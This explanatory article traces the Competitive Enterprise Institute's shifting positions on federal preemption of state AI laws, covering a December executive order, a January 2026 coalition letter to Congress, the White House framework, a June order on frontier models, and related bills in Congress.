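On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to bring lawsuits, told federal agencies to review state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that did not comply, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). CEI responded with a short release quoting Melugin, who said, "We need federal preemption of most state AI regulation," and wanted Congress to "codify this approach".

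Her word "most" left room for some state laws, unlike the May blog post. The headline of CEI's release, *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, overstated what Trump had done, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The administration would have to persuade a court that federal law already displaced the state law, have an agency issue a valid rule displacing it, or get Congress to pass a statute. Melugin's request that Congress codify the policy makes more sense given these limits.

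Melugin's release praised "a sensible federal framework". Four days later her colleague Crews published his much warier post, which asked for almost no federal rules. Both wanted preemption, but they described very different laws to go with it.

### The letter of January 2026

On January 28, 2026, Melugin signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a joint letter to members of Congress. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, led the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. The 43 signers included the R Street Institute, Americans for Tax Reform and two trade groups that represent large technology companies, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The signers wrote "on behalf of our respective organizations", so the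 letter commits CEI, unlike Melugin's newspaper articles.

The signers asked for much less than the House had passed.

| | House text, May 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Joint letter, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ten years | Five years | "Temporary", with no number of years |
| State laws affected | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Laws aimed at AI, with exceptions that included child safety and likeness, subject to the burden test | "Certain" laws specific to AI, which the letter does not identify |
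| Means | Direct ban on enforcement | Condition on broadband money | Preemption by Congress, with no mention of broadband money |
| Federal rules to follow | None | None | A "comprehensive, durable national approach" |

The signers also addressed Carson's objection, in effect, by saying that their proposal was "not about leaving AI unregulated" and that existing laws would continue to apply while Congress worked on a framework. They added that a few states could end up setting national standards by default. This is a better argument for preemption than a count of bills because it identifies a harm to people outside those states.

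The letter was easier to sign partly because it left the hardest choices open. It did not specify, for example, whether Colorado's AI Act was among the "certain" laws or what the national framework should require, so a group that wanted detailed federal rules could sign it alongside one that wanted almost none. The letter's language was a departure for CEI, which had told Congress a year earlier to rely on existing regulatory frameworks and was now asking for a "comprehensive" one.

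In March the White House published a legislative framework that urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy and to pass new laws on child protection, intellectual property and free speech. A March 24 letter published by Independent Women (2026), a conservative women's group, asked Congress to adopt the framework. Its 32 signers included 28 of the 43 organisations behind the January letter, but not CEI.

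CEI gave no public reason for staying out, and it may have missed the deadline or declined for some minor reason. R Street and 13 other January signers were also absent. But the framework's child-protection plank would have been awkward for CEI. *Jessica Melugin*, CEI's page on her work, lists a statement against the KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill that passed the House. She thought the bill would limit protected speech and replace parents' judgment with regulators'.

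### Federal oversight of advanced AI

By mid-2026 CEI was worrying more openly about the federal government. In June the White House issued an executive order on the most capable AI models, and CEI published comments by Crews and Melugin in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Crews credited the administration with rejecting formal licensing, but he was troubled by its plans to identify "frontier" models, choose "trusted partners" and coordinate how companies release their systems. He warned that cooperation on cybersecurity could become "industrial policy by another name". Melugin said the order "leaves plenty of room for future regulatory overreach".

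Neither of them mentioned state laws, but their comments are relevant to preemption because they describe the federal government that would be in charge if the states had to withdraw. The June order was a concrete example of the federal role Crews had feared in December, though it had no licensing requirement.

Melugin, who signed the January letter and made most of CEI's public case for preemption, has since left her post as technology director, according to CEI's page on her.

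### Preemption in Congress and the agencies

The closest match in Congress to CEI's January request is the draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state rules for three years, which fits the "temporary" preemption CEI asked for but does not mean CEI endorses the draft. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, described the draft as a compromise on both the scope and the length of preemption. Crews's objection to new federal rules would apply to any duties the bill placed on developers.

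Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the draft, a new bipartisan House proposal, had met "withering criticism" from key members of both parties.

Two senators who had brought down the moratorium were by then promoting national legislation. Blackburn was calling for "one national standard", and Cantwell had joined Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, on the Future of AI Innovation Act. Their bill would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would help agencies develop voluntary best practices. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and implicitly displace state laws. That is doubtful, since courts usually look for a dense scheme of binding federal rules before they find that Congress has left the states no room to regulate. Still, Blackburn's position confirms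 that a senator could oppose the 2025 moratorium and still support preemption.

Agencies had also been slow to carry out Trump's December order. By June 22 the Commerce Department was late with its review of state AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. That held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was supposed to wait for the review before considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a statement on when its power to police deception preempts state rules. Fortune found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state over its AI laws.
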